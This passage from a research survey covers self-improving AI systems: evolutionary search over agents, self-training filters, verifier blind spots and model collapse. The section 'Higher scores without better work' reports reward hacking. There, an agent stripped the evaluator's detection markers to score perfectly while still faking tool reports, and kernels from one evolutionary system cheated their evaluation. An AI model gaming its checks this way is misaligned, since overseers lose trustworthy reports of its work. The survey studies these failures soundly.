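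The training objective also favours the best attempts. It weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its reward and β controls how strongly the best ones count. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Ordinary training on the average reward would discourage the first, leave the second alone and encourage the third. With β = 1, the new objective also discourages the second, because its weight is only 0.73 times the average weight.

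Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the archive and the training separately on a competition to write a fast GPU kernel, giving every version the same number of candidates.

| Training during the search | Archive | Fastest kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 5,352 |
| Favouring the best attempts | No | 5,274 |
| None | Yes | 2,061 |
| On the average reward | Yes | 1,986 |
| Favouring the best attempts | Yes | 1,203 |

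The archive alone cut the time by 61%, while training alone made almost no difference. Together they beat the fastest human entry, which took 1,371 microseconds. Training seems to have helped here only when the model could start from good earlier solutions and the objective favoured exceptional ones.

An archive is not always so important. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which concerns dividing a set of whole numbers into two halves, researchers try to lower an upper bound. AlphaEvolve reduced it from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover later reduced it to 0.380876. But 25,600 independent samples from gpt-oss-120b, with no archive or training, reached 0.380906, which was better than AlphaEvolve's result. AlphaEvolve used older Gemini models, so differences between published records can reflect the model and the amount of sampling as much as the search method.

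Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, including the failures. TTT-Discover only tied the record on two circle-packing problems, fell short on a second inequality from the AlphaEvolve collection, and did not significantly beat the best human on another GPU kernel. Training targets a single solution to one problem, so any improvement in the model may not help with the next problem.

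### An agent that edits its own code

In the systems above, people write the software that runs the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine lets the agent change part of the software that produces new versions of the agent. Zhang and colleagues used a benchmark test in place of the proof that the original Gödel machine would require.

The system started with a simple coding agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system selected an agent as the parent. OpenAI's o1 model read the record of a task the parent had failed and proposed one general improvement, which the parent then added to its own code. The resulting agent attempted ten benchmark tasks and, if it could still edit code, 50 more. The strongest agents in the SWE-bench experiment attempted 200 tasks in all.

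The archive kept every agent that could still edit a codebase, even if it scored worse than its parent. Scores affected only the choice of later parents. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench Verified scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

Useful changes included viewing selected lines of a file, replacing an exact piece of text instead of rewriting the whole file, and making several attempts before choosing one. Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three restricted versions:

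| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement because the starting agent made every change, so the improver never got better. The score on SWE-bench Verified still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the gain did not require a better improver. The other 11 points seem to have come from improved agents making better changes to their successors. Consistent with this, 51% of the agents from the full system could still edit code, compared with 33% when the improver was fixed.

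The evidence for those 11 points is limited. Zhang and colleagues report one SWE-bench run of each version, and the full run cost about $22,000, more than twice as much as the runs with a frozen improver or no archive. They repeated the full system three times on Polyglot, a multi-language coding benchmark, where it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These repeats show that the gain on Polyglot was not due to chance, but not how much the restricted versions vary.

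Choosing the best of many agents on a small test also exaggerates the gain, because the winner was probably lucky. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the small test but 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent's score barely changed, at 14.2% on the full benchmark.

The o1 model could read SWE-bench's private tests when it proposed improvements, so its changes could have included answers to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. The best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, which memorised SWE-bench answers could not explain.

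How much the changes helped depended on the underlying model. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% and the starting agent 19.0%. But the changes from the Polyglot run, in which OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the tasks, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its model's weights, its benchmark or the rule for choosing parents. Later systems relax some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes modifications. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on an agent's descendants. This measure favours agents that lead to good successors, though these agents may not have the highest scores themselves.

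### AIDE²: eight days of changes to a research agent

AIDE, an agent from the company Weco, searches through candidate programs for machine-learning tasks. In 2026 Weco introduced AIDE², which adds an outer loop that rewrites AIDE itself. According to AI Engineer's profile of Weco, the loop selects improvements under fixed evaluation budgets. Otherwise, a new version could win just by running more experiments.

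The technology site Noqta reports that one eight-day run produced two notable versions, AIDE47 and AIDE85. Weco tested them against the starting agent, AIDE0, and the production version its engineers had refined for two years. It used three benchmarks that the loop had never used to select changes, covering machine-learning engineering, competitive programming and weather forecasting. Both new versions beat both older ones on all three.

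On the machine-learning benchmark MLE-Bench Lite, AIDE47 improved the score by 0.053 (p = 0.0024) and AIDE85 by 0.042 (p = 0.0041). Differences this large would be unlikely if the agents being compared were equally good. However, the p-values apply only to the finished agents, so we can't use them to estimate how often another eight-day run would produce agents this good. AIDE85 also gained less than AIDE47, so this benchmark provides no evidence of continued improvement between the two versions. The benchmarks measure how well the agents do research tasks, not how well they would rewrite an agent.

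### What one run can establish

One run is enough to establish a result that others can check directly. Anyone can confirm TTT-Discover's new bound on the minimum overlap problem by evaluating its solution at a finite set of points, and can check a faster kernel by testing its correctness and timing it again. But developers of these expensive systems seldom provide the repeated runs and controls needed to show how often the method succeeds, which part of it was responsible for the result and whether the gains would continue.

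In *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification*, Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan (2026) studied agents that edit a workflow for writing Lean proofs. Over five runs, the agents tested 51 quick repairs made without looking for the cause of a failure. These repairs raised the pass rate by 8.7 percentage points on average, but 20 of the 51 lowered it.

Jiang and colleagues then compared an ordinary self-improvement loop with one that investigates the cause of recurring failures and runs a diagnostic test before editing. They ran each method three times for 24 hours and tested the results on 48 problems kept out of the loop. The starting workflow solved 29.4% of these problems, the ordinary loop averaged 49.4% (standard deviation 2.8 points), and the investigating loop averaged 71.2% (standard deviation 1.9 points). The gap between the two loops is far larger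 than the variation between runs, which is good evidence that the investigating loop works better on this kind of task.

### Higher scores without better work

Ways of exploiting a flawed evaluator can spread through an archive, as they can through training, because a candidate that scores well by exploiting a flaw is more likely to be chosen as a parent. Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop an agent from reporting results from tools it had never run. Their evaluator detected these false reports using special markers in the agent's logs. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade changing them, and it still made false reports. It scored higher than another version that had made real progress on the problem.

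The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agent because they found this kind of cheating was more common when the agent could read it. Hiding the code reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it. They also ran every agent in an isolated environment and recorded all changes to the code, which lets people trace a suspicious score to the edit that caused it.

The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that Sakana AI announced speedups of 10 to 100 times for GPU kernels written by an evolutionary system. It also reports that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

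A candidate can also follow the rules but raise its score more than its usefulness. TTT-Discover found a method that removes noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells better than existing methods, as judged by one measure of error. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave no reward to programs that did too badly on a second measure, so that the search would not improve the first at the expense of everything else. They also tested the final program on two datasets that the search had not used, and it again did better than existing methods. The biologist who reviewed the result still cautioned that such gains may not lead to new biological insights.

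Even an evaluator that can't be cheated limits the search once it can no longer distinguish better candidates from worse ones. In *who evaluates the evaluator*, Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) observe that self-improving agents tend to improve for a while and then level off, and that the point where they level off depends partly on how well the score measures improvement. In *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge team describes its new method for getting past this plateau. Nearly all the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed, however, describe systems that improve against a fixed, external evaluator, and very few describe systems that can change their own standard of improvement without human review.

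## Experiments that vary the filter

Several teams have run tests like the one in *daVinci-Agency*, changing only the filter in the loop. Most of these experiments use small open models, usually from Alibaba's Qwen family. Few repeat the training to see how much the results vary, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

### Does filtering help?

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested whether a model can improve on questions that come with no answers. They gave Qwen3-4B about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 programming questions. The model wrote one, four or eight solutions to each question and then acted as its own judge, in three stages:

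1. It read the solution alone, guessed what the question had been, and compared its guess with the real question.
2. It looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It decided whether the solution was complete and correct.

The model ran each stage one, three or five times, and a solution had to pass every time to be accepted. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the accepted solutions. The table shows the change in score from the original model, in percentage points, averaged over two held-out benchmarks per subject.

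| Solutions per question | Repeats of each stage | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| 1 | 5 | +1.5 | +2.6 | +4.0 |
| 4 | 1 | +3.2 | +2.3 | −1.3 |
| 8 | 5 | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

The benefit of filtering is clearest for code. The two code benchmarks are sets of contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which sorts problems by release date. Training on unfiltered solutions lowered the scores from 45.1% to 43.0% and from 37.5% to 36.4%, while using the strictest filter with eight solutions per question raised them to 49.0% and 41.9%. A lenient filter with four solutions per question did almost as badly as no filter.

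In mathematics and science, the model improved even without a filter, and in science five of the nine filtered versions did worse than the unfiltered one. In both subjects, the strictest filter did worse than no filter when the model wrote only one solution per question, probably because too few solutions passed. A strict filter therefore seems to need many candidate solutions, although on code it worked well even with one per question.

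Keeping more of the accepted solutions did not help either. When the researchers kept every accepted mathematics solution instead of one per question, the average gain fell from 8.4 points to 4.9. (The paper's headline gains of 16.7, 11.1 and 8.3 points add the two benchmarks in each subject together, so they are twice the averages in the table.)

Adding a majority vote can also turn a loss into a gain. *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crescent, in which the model writes the questions as well as the answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote 75,000 word problems, changed those too similar to others, and answered each one five times. The researchers kept the most common answer to each problem and fine-tuned the model on the results. With five worked examples in the prompt, its score on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 77.6%. Without the vote it fell to 73.0%, and without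 the step that varied the questions it fell to 71.1%, so the choice of questions mattered at least as much as the filter on the answers.

### What should the filter check?

In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) looks for a way to remove lucky guesses that pass answer checks, such as a solution that claims 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45.

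Zhang's method, Verified Self-Improvement, also checks the steps. It recalculates the arithmetic, looks for quantities that change value without explanation, and rejects impossible values such as a negative number of people. Zhang compared it with three other filters over five rounds, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking and the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem. The model scored 80.5% on the test problems before training.

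| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 | Score after round 1 | Score after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 7,473 | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| Majority vote | 47,561 | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Final answer | 46,836 | 84.8% | 85.8% |
| Final answer and steps | 30,983 | 84.2% | 91.0% |

The step checks rejected about 34% of the solutions with correct answers. This gave no advantage after one round, but the model trained with step checks kept improving in later rounds, while the answer-only version levelled off. The benefit carried over to MATH-500, where the score rose from 45.5% to 51.2% with step checks and to 46.2% with answer checks alone. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) likewise reports that keeping only correct solutions stabilises repeated fine-tuning.

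The step filter is much weaker than a proof checker. It accepts a solution if at least 80% of the calculations it can parse are correct, so a solution with one wrong multiplication among five calculations gets through. Solutions with no parsable calculations pass the arithmetic check automatically, and these made up about 22% of the solutions with correct answers in round 1.

The unfiltered version received less than a sixth as much data as the answer-filtered one, so wrong answers may not be the only reason it got worse. Zhang also cut off test answers at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model trained to reason at length. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to finish in time, although this would not easily explain why checking steps worked better than checking answers.

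Lee and Liang found a similar benefit from checking several things separately. With eight mathematics solutions per question, the average gain was 4.9 points for a judge that checked only whether each solution was correct and 8.4 points for the three-stage judge. The three-stage judge made about four times as many model calls, so the extra computing may account for part of the difference.

Solutions with wrong answers can still be useful training data if they show good reasoning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) describes models that were trained first on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. Some models started with wrong solutions that showed useful habits, such as checking work, backtracking and setting subgoals, and they did about as well as models that started with correct solutions. A filter that checks answers would have discarded the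 wrong solutions. However, the later reinforcement learning could correct bad conclusions, which a loop that only imitates its kept outputs cannot do.

### Who should do the checking?

*SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares executed tests with a judge in a loop that leaves the model's weights unchanged. GPT-4o writes plain-language descriptions of the functions in an existing program, then tries to recreate the code from the descriptions alone. When the new code fails, the model revises the descriptions. The evaluation covers 20 Python modules and measures success by running the recreated code on 760 hidden tests.

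| Feedback during the search | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|
| The hidden tests themselves | 94.8% |
| Tests written by the model | 93.2% |
| Model-written tests with much lower coverage | 87.5% |
| Language-model judge, no execution | 73.6% |

Running even a sparse set of tests worked much better than using the judge. The judge still helped, because the code initially passed only about 41% of the tests. Using the judge produced roughly three-fifths as much improvement as using the model-written tests.

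The comparison changes the information available to the filter as well as whether the code runs. The model chose the test inputs, but the expected outputs came from running the original program, which was correct by definition. The judge only compared the new code with its description, so code that faithfully followed a wrong description would still deserve a high mark. Some of the 19.6-point gap therefore reflects information that the judge did not have. That information would not be available for a new program, because there would be no correct version to run.

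A judge can also improve with training. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model often misses the flaw in a solution but can find it when shown a correct one. They record how the model judges with the correct solution in view, then train it to judge the same way without that solution. They also reward it for correct verdicts.

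The experiment tested the judge while keeping the generator, Qwen3-8B, fixed. The generator wrote a solution, received the judge's verdict and comments, and revised its work for up to 20 rounds. "Hard" problems are those the generator had solved in fewer than 20% of its earlier attempts, and "hardest" problems are those it had never solved.

| Problems | Untrained judge | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
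| Hard mathematics | 20.6% | 27.4% |
| Hard science | 11.4% | 42.4% |
| Hardest science | 2.1% | 21.0% |

On the science problems, using the untrained judge was hardly better than using no judge. After training, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters matched the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge on hard mathematics.

The judge in this experiment filters solutions and also writes comments that help the generator revise them. To isolate the effect of the comments, Wu and Raghunathan supplied perfect verdicts and changed only the comments. On hard mathematics, the untrained judge's comments added 5.2 points compared with only telling the generator that its solution seemed wrong, and the trained judge's comments added another 3.2. Training also made the judge a better filter, since it chose better among independent solutions, which the generator wrote without seeing its comments.

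The researchers then trained the generator to revise its work using the judge's comments, and rewarded it only if the final answer matched the known one. On the hard and hardest mathematics problems combined, the generator's first-attempt success rate without a judge rose from 23.7% to 31.2%. Training with an untrained judge raised it to 29.8%, so most of the gain came from practice at revising rather than better judging. The method needs reference solutions to train the judge, which limits its use on unsolved problems.

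### Errors the judge cannot see

A loop can remove the errors that its judge detects and leave the rest. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 answers, 400 of them wrong, and the judge detects 240 of the wrong ones. Developers correct those 240 and train the generator on the corrections, but the other 160 remain uncorrected.

| | Before training | If training removes every detected kind of error |
|---|---|---|
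| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 240 | 0 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 160 | 160 |
| True error rate | 40% | 16% |
| Error rate according to the judge | 24% | 0% |
| Share of wrong answers accepted | 40% | 100% |

The generator has improved, but the judge can no longer detect any of its mistakes. This simple calculation assumes that training on one kind of error never fixes another. It also treats the corrections as separate from the accepted answers, whereas in an ordinary generate-and-filter loop the 160 accepted mistakes would enter the training data as good examples.

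Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured how many errors real judges miss. They studied systems that save money by having a small model answer first and a judge send doubtful answers to a stronger model. They used mathematics problems with known answers and hid those answers from the judges.

| Generator | Judge | Problems | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
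| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | GPT-4o mini | GSM8K | 12% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | GPT-4o mini | GSM8K | 55% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | GPT-4o mini | Hard MATH | 42% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini | Hard MATH | 5–9% |

Stronger generators make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are more convincing. Similarly, wrong programs from stronger models passed Iyengar's tests more often. The 55% figure has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and the rates for the three largest generators are too close to rank.

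Stronger judges missed far fewer errors but also rejected more correct work. GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers to the hard MATH problems, although only 39% were wrong. Because it missed few errors, this implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct answers.

The researchers then ran the full loop with the 7B generator, training it on the stronger model's corrections to rejected answers. The judge's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true error rate of the answers sent to users ranged from 14% to 32%.

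This does not show that the missed errors survived training, because the generator got worse overall. Rajput and colleagues think that training on only the hardest examples, in another model's style, damaged it. They also ran the loop only once. Lasting hidden errors appeared only in a simulation with a simple classifier, where the error rate fell from 33% to 25% and then stopped falling, while a perfect judge brought it to zero. Training on accepted answers as well as corrections left the error rate higher, at 30%.

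Two remedies helped in the simulation. Using four judges with different weaknesses cut the final error rate from 25% to 14% but required four times as much judging. Checking a random 40% of the items against the correct answers cut it only to 22%, because many of the checks went to items the judge already handled well. Such checks are still useful for monitoring, since they can reveal errors the judge misses.

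### Training without a correctness filter

Filtering answers for correctness does not always help. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared many ways of building reasoning data from a teacher model's answers and found no method of filtering those answers that clearly improved the student. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) found that filtering by difficulty and filtering by length each lowered the scores of a model that reasons about images and text, and attributes this to a loss of variety. Neither filter checked correctness, so these results show only that discarding data can lower scores.

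A correctness filter has little to remove when the teacher is good. If 90% of the teacher's answers are right, even a perfect filter can raise the correct share only from 90% to 100%, and it will mostly remove answers to difficult questions. Some of the wrong answers may also contain reasoning worth learning. The OpenThoughts result is therefore consistent with the finding that filtering helps in self-training.

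Simple self-distillation is harder to explain this way, because the model learns only from itself. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had six models each write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed empty responses and one-line stubs but ran no tests, then fine-tuned each model on its own remaining solutions. All six improved on LiveCodeBench v6.

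| Model | Pass@1 before and after | Pass@5 before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 |

The Apple researchers explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of choice in writing code. After `if n ==`, usually only one value makes sense, while at the start of a function, several approaches may work. Lowering the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) prevents mistakes in the first case but also reduces useful variety in the second. Training can remove unlikely words where only one choice makes sense and preserve the alternatives elsewhere.

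Adjusting the temperature without training raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct to only 43.5%, far below the 55.3% it reached after training, which supports this account. The method can also filter individual words, though it doesn't check whether the finished programs work. While writing the training solutions, the model could be limited to its most likely next words, such as the top ten. In a search over different settings, the best run with such a limit scored 49.7%, higher than every run without one.

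This result seems to contradict Lee and Liang, who found that unfiltered training made Qwen3-4B worse at code. But the two teams used different versions of the model, and Lee and Liang used one standard sampling setting throughout, while the Apple team chose settings for each model. The Apple team also tried out settings on LiveCodeBench v6, which may have inflated the scores there. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 12.9 points on v6 but 8.5 on the older LiveCodeBench v5. Unfiltered training can therefore help with code, but the sampling settings seem to matter a great deal.

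### Using existing ability more reliably

One explanation for all these gains from unfiltered training is sharpening, in which training makes a model more likely to give the answers it already gives most often. If sharpening were the only effect, success on a single attempt should rise more than success within five attempts, because extra attempts add little when the answers become more alike.

The self-distillation results differ by model family. Pass@5 rose more than pass@1 in all four Qwen models, so sharpening alone does not explain their gains. Pass@1 rose more than pass@5 in Llama (3.5 points against 1.0) and GPT-OSS (5.3 against 1.9), as expected from sharpening. The smaller pass@5 gain could reflect limited room for improvement in GPT-OSS, but not in Llama.

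Crescent offers another sign that training can bring out ability a model already has. Training raised the Llama model's GSM8K score from 34.5% to 63.3% without examples in the prompt, but the original model already scored 75.9% with five worked examples. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o examine 453 questions that the model newly got right, and it attributed only 63 to problems with extracting the answer. Most of the improvement was therefore in the reasoning, but worked examples could bring out much of that reasoning without training.

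### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's benchmark scores even when the rewards carry no information about correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards gave Llama and OLMo 2 models little benefit or made them worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

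Random rewards favour right and wrong answers equally, so their effects should roughly cancel out. The review gives three competing explanations for why they did not.

Many reinforcement-learning methods use clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of an output. Clipping might push the model towards what it already tends to write. For example, Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of computer code, which may help it solve math problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and does not teach it which answers are right.

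Qwen2.5-Math-7B appears to have memorised many MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training with random rewards might have helped it recall memorised answers. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains, which is good evidence that memorisation contributed to the MATH-500 result.

Other researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to guide learning. They also report gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family, and memorisation by Qwen would not explain those gains.

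*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the effect is not confined to Qwen. The researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results depended heavily on whether the prompt also contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the instruction prompts useful behaviour, which some of the random updates reinforce by chance. How much a model gains also depends on its earlier training.

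These findings make the choice of benchmark important in filter experiments. Lee and Liang tested their Qwen models partly on the 2026 AIME, which took place after the models' release, so memorised answers cannot explain the gains there. Zhang compared answer checks with step checks on GSM8K and MATH-500, which are both older than the model, so memorisation could have raised the scores for every filter. To show how much of each gain came from the selection, the comparison would need a version trained on as many randomly chosen solutions as the filter kept.

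## Experiments that repeat the loop over many rounds

Over many rounds, both the improvements and the mistakes of a loop can build up.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports that language models deteriorate when each is trained on text written by the one before, an effect called model collapse. The models produced ordinary text, and no filter checked it for correctness. Models collapse partly because rare material gets lost. If one text in 1,000 has some unusual feature, a random sample of 1,000 texts will contain no example of it about 37% of the time, and a new model trained only on that sample cannot learn it.

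Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most collapse experiments discarded the old data in every round, whereas developers usually add new data to what they have. They tested both approaches by training small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and a fresh model then learned either from the new stories alone or from all the stories so far.

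When new stories replaced old ones, the error on held-out stories rose for every model, and by the eighth round one model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the error stayed level or fell. Accumulation also gives each model more text, so in a control the data grew just as fast but came only from the latest model. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than with replacement, so keeping the older data mattered more than having a larger amount.

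GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in this experiment was also machine-written, though it came from outside the loop. Accumulating data did not fully protect a generator of human faces, which still got slowly worse and lost details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) mentions a contrary result, in which collapse persists even with a mixture of real and synthetic data, and suggests that a long-running loop may need fresh real data in each round.

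### Repeated pre-training on OLMo 2

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, looked for collapse in much larger models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. In each round, the model generated one billion tokens of text and then continued pre-training on that text alone. It began each passage with no prompt or with a few tokens from its original training data. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

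| Model | Tokens in prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B | 3 | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B | 64 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B | 0 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B | 3 | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B | 64 | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The declines are small, but the average fell in every round of all six runs. The training settings do not explain this, because with the same settings, a billion tokens from the corpus that OLMo 2's developers used for the next stage of training raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 and left the 13B model's at 65.3. A more likely cause is the quality of the generated text. GPT-4o preferred the original corpus to the 7B model's unprompted writing in 86% of comparisons after one round and 98% after three.

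The researchers also tried a quality filter. They had the 7B model write three times as much text, sorted it by perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model) and trained on one third at a time. The least surprising third gave an average of 59.8, the middle third 59.9 and the most surprising third 59.5. The best result only matched the starting model. The test covered a single round at one model size, so it doesn't show whether such a filter would slow the decline over several rounds.

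This filter used the model's own perplexity scores for its text, so it added no outside information. Checking solutions against an answer key adds such information, which lets a loop train on solutions that are right more often than the model's usual output. Nakamura and colleagues similarly attribute successful self-improvement to human-designed pipelines that bring in outside knowledge.

Nakamura and colleagues tested general knowledge and reasoning. Most experiments with a correctness filter instead train and test a model on one kind of task, so the training could damage the model's other abilities without anyone noticing.

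### Gains by round with a correctness filter

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* describes a loop that replaced all its training data in every round, as the early collapse experiments did, but kept only solutions with correct answers. Google's Gemma 2 models wrote ten solutions to each GSM8K training problem. The researchers then fine-tuned the current model on 2,000 correct solutions, at most one per problem, and repeated the process. They tested each model on 500 other problems.

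| Model | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Pass@1 | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Pass@20 | 76.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Pass@1 | 66.4% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | not run |
| Gemma 2 9B | Pass@20 | 88.4% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.2% | not run |

Replacing the data did not cause collapse over these few rounds, but the first round produced about two-thirds of the smaller model's total gain in pass@1 and more than nine-tenths of the larger model's. Some of that early gain may have come from better formatting, because the test required the right format as well as the right answer.

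Pass@20 barely changed after the first round. The later rounds therefore made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve within 20 attempts, but enabled them to solve few new ones. Results on 140 programming-contest problems were similar but noisier. The smaller model's pass@1 rose from 0.90% to 1.14%, while the number of problems it solved within 50 attempts rose from 8 to 13 and then fell to 11.

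Theorem proving shows a similar curve. *OptProver* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover from olympiad problems to optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a quantity. The prover searched for proofs of statements from Lean's library, textbooks and translated exercises, then learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. After two rounds of this expert iteration, pass@1 on 400 optimization theorems had risen from 13.25% to 28.75%, and pass@32 from 32% to 50%.

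The first round gave the largest gain, and each later round added less. Li and colleagues think the prover quickly learned the easy and moderate problems, which left theorems with long proofs, in which a single error makes the attempt fail. Pass@32 rose substantially, in contrast to Gemma's plateau. Optimization was largely new to this prover, so it had more to learn than how to succeed more reliably.

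The source of the proofs mattered too. When the researchers fine-tuned the starting prover directly on formalized textbook proofs, its score fell, even though Lean had accepted every step in them. They attribute the drop to the proofs' unfamiliar style, which led the prover to suggest valid steps that did not advance the proof. Singh and colleagues' PaLM 2 model likewise learned more from model-written solutions than from human ones.

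### Ten rounds of self-critique

Improvement can also stall when a model repeatedly rewrites its answer without training. DeVilling (*The Mirror Loop*, 2025) asked three small commercial models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to improve their own answers ten times. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model received one outside check in the third round, such as a calculation or a verified fact.

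Without the check, the share of the text that the models changed between versions fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Claude 3 Haiku's revisions shrank the most, by 84%, and Gemini's the least, by 37%. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or fell slightly, so the smaller changes don't suggest that the answers were settling on the truth.

One check made the next revision larger, raising the amount of change from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth, an increase of 28%. The models therefore responded to new information, but the larger edits were not necessarily better. The models were also small, even by 2025 standards. Even so, the survey by Chen and colleagues describes the same lesson across the field. After earlier experiments found that models could rarely correct their own reasoning without help, almost all new self-revision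 systems began to use an outside signal, such as executed code or a search result.

### How pass@1 can rise while pass@100 falls

The plateau in Gemma's pass@20 leaves it unclear whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where pass@k for large k falls after training in some experiments. An example with two problems shows how the average success rate can rise with one attempt per problem but fall with 100.

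| | Success rate before | Pass@100 before | Success rate after | Pass@100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 40% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Problem B | 3% | 95% | 0.2% | 18% |
| Average | 21.5% | 98% | 40.1% | 59% |

Training doubles the success rate on problem A, which nearly doubles the average pass@1. Pass@100 doesn't improve because 100 attempts were already enough to solve A. On problem B, the success rate drops by less than three percentage points, which hardly affects pass@1, but 100 attempts now usually fail.

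Training can cause such a drop without penalising a correct solution to B. With eight attempts per update, there is a 78% chance that none solves B, in which case B gives GRPO no learning signal. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make the model more likely to use the approaches that work on those problems. If B needs an unusual approach, the model becomes less likely to generate it.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

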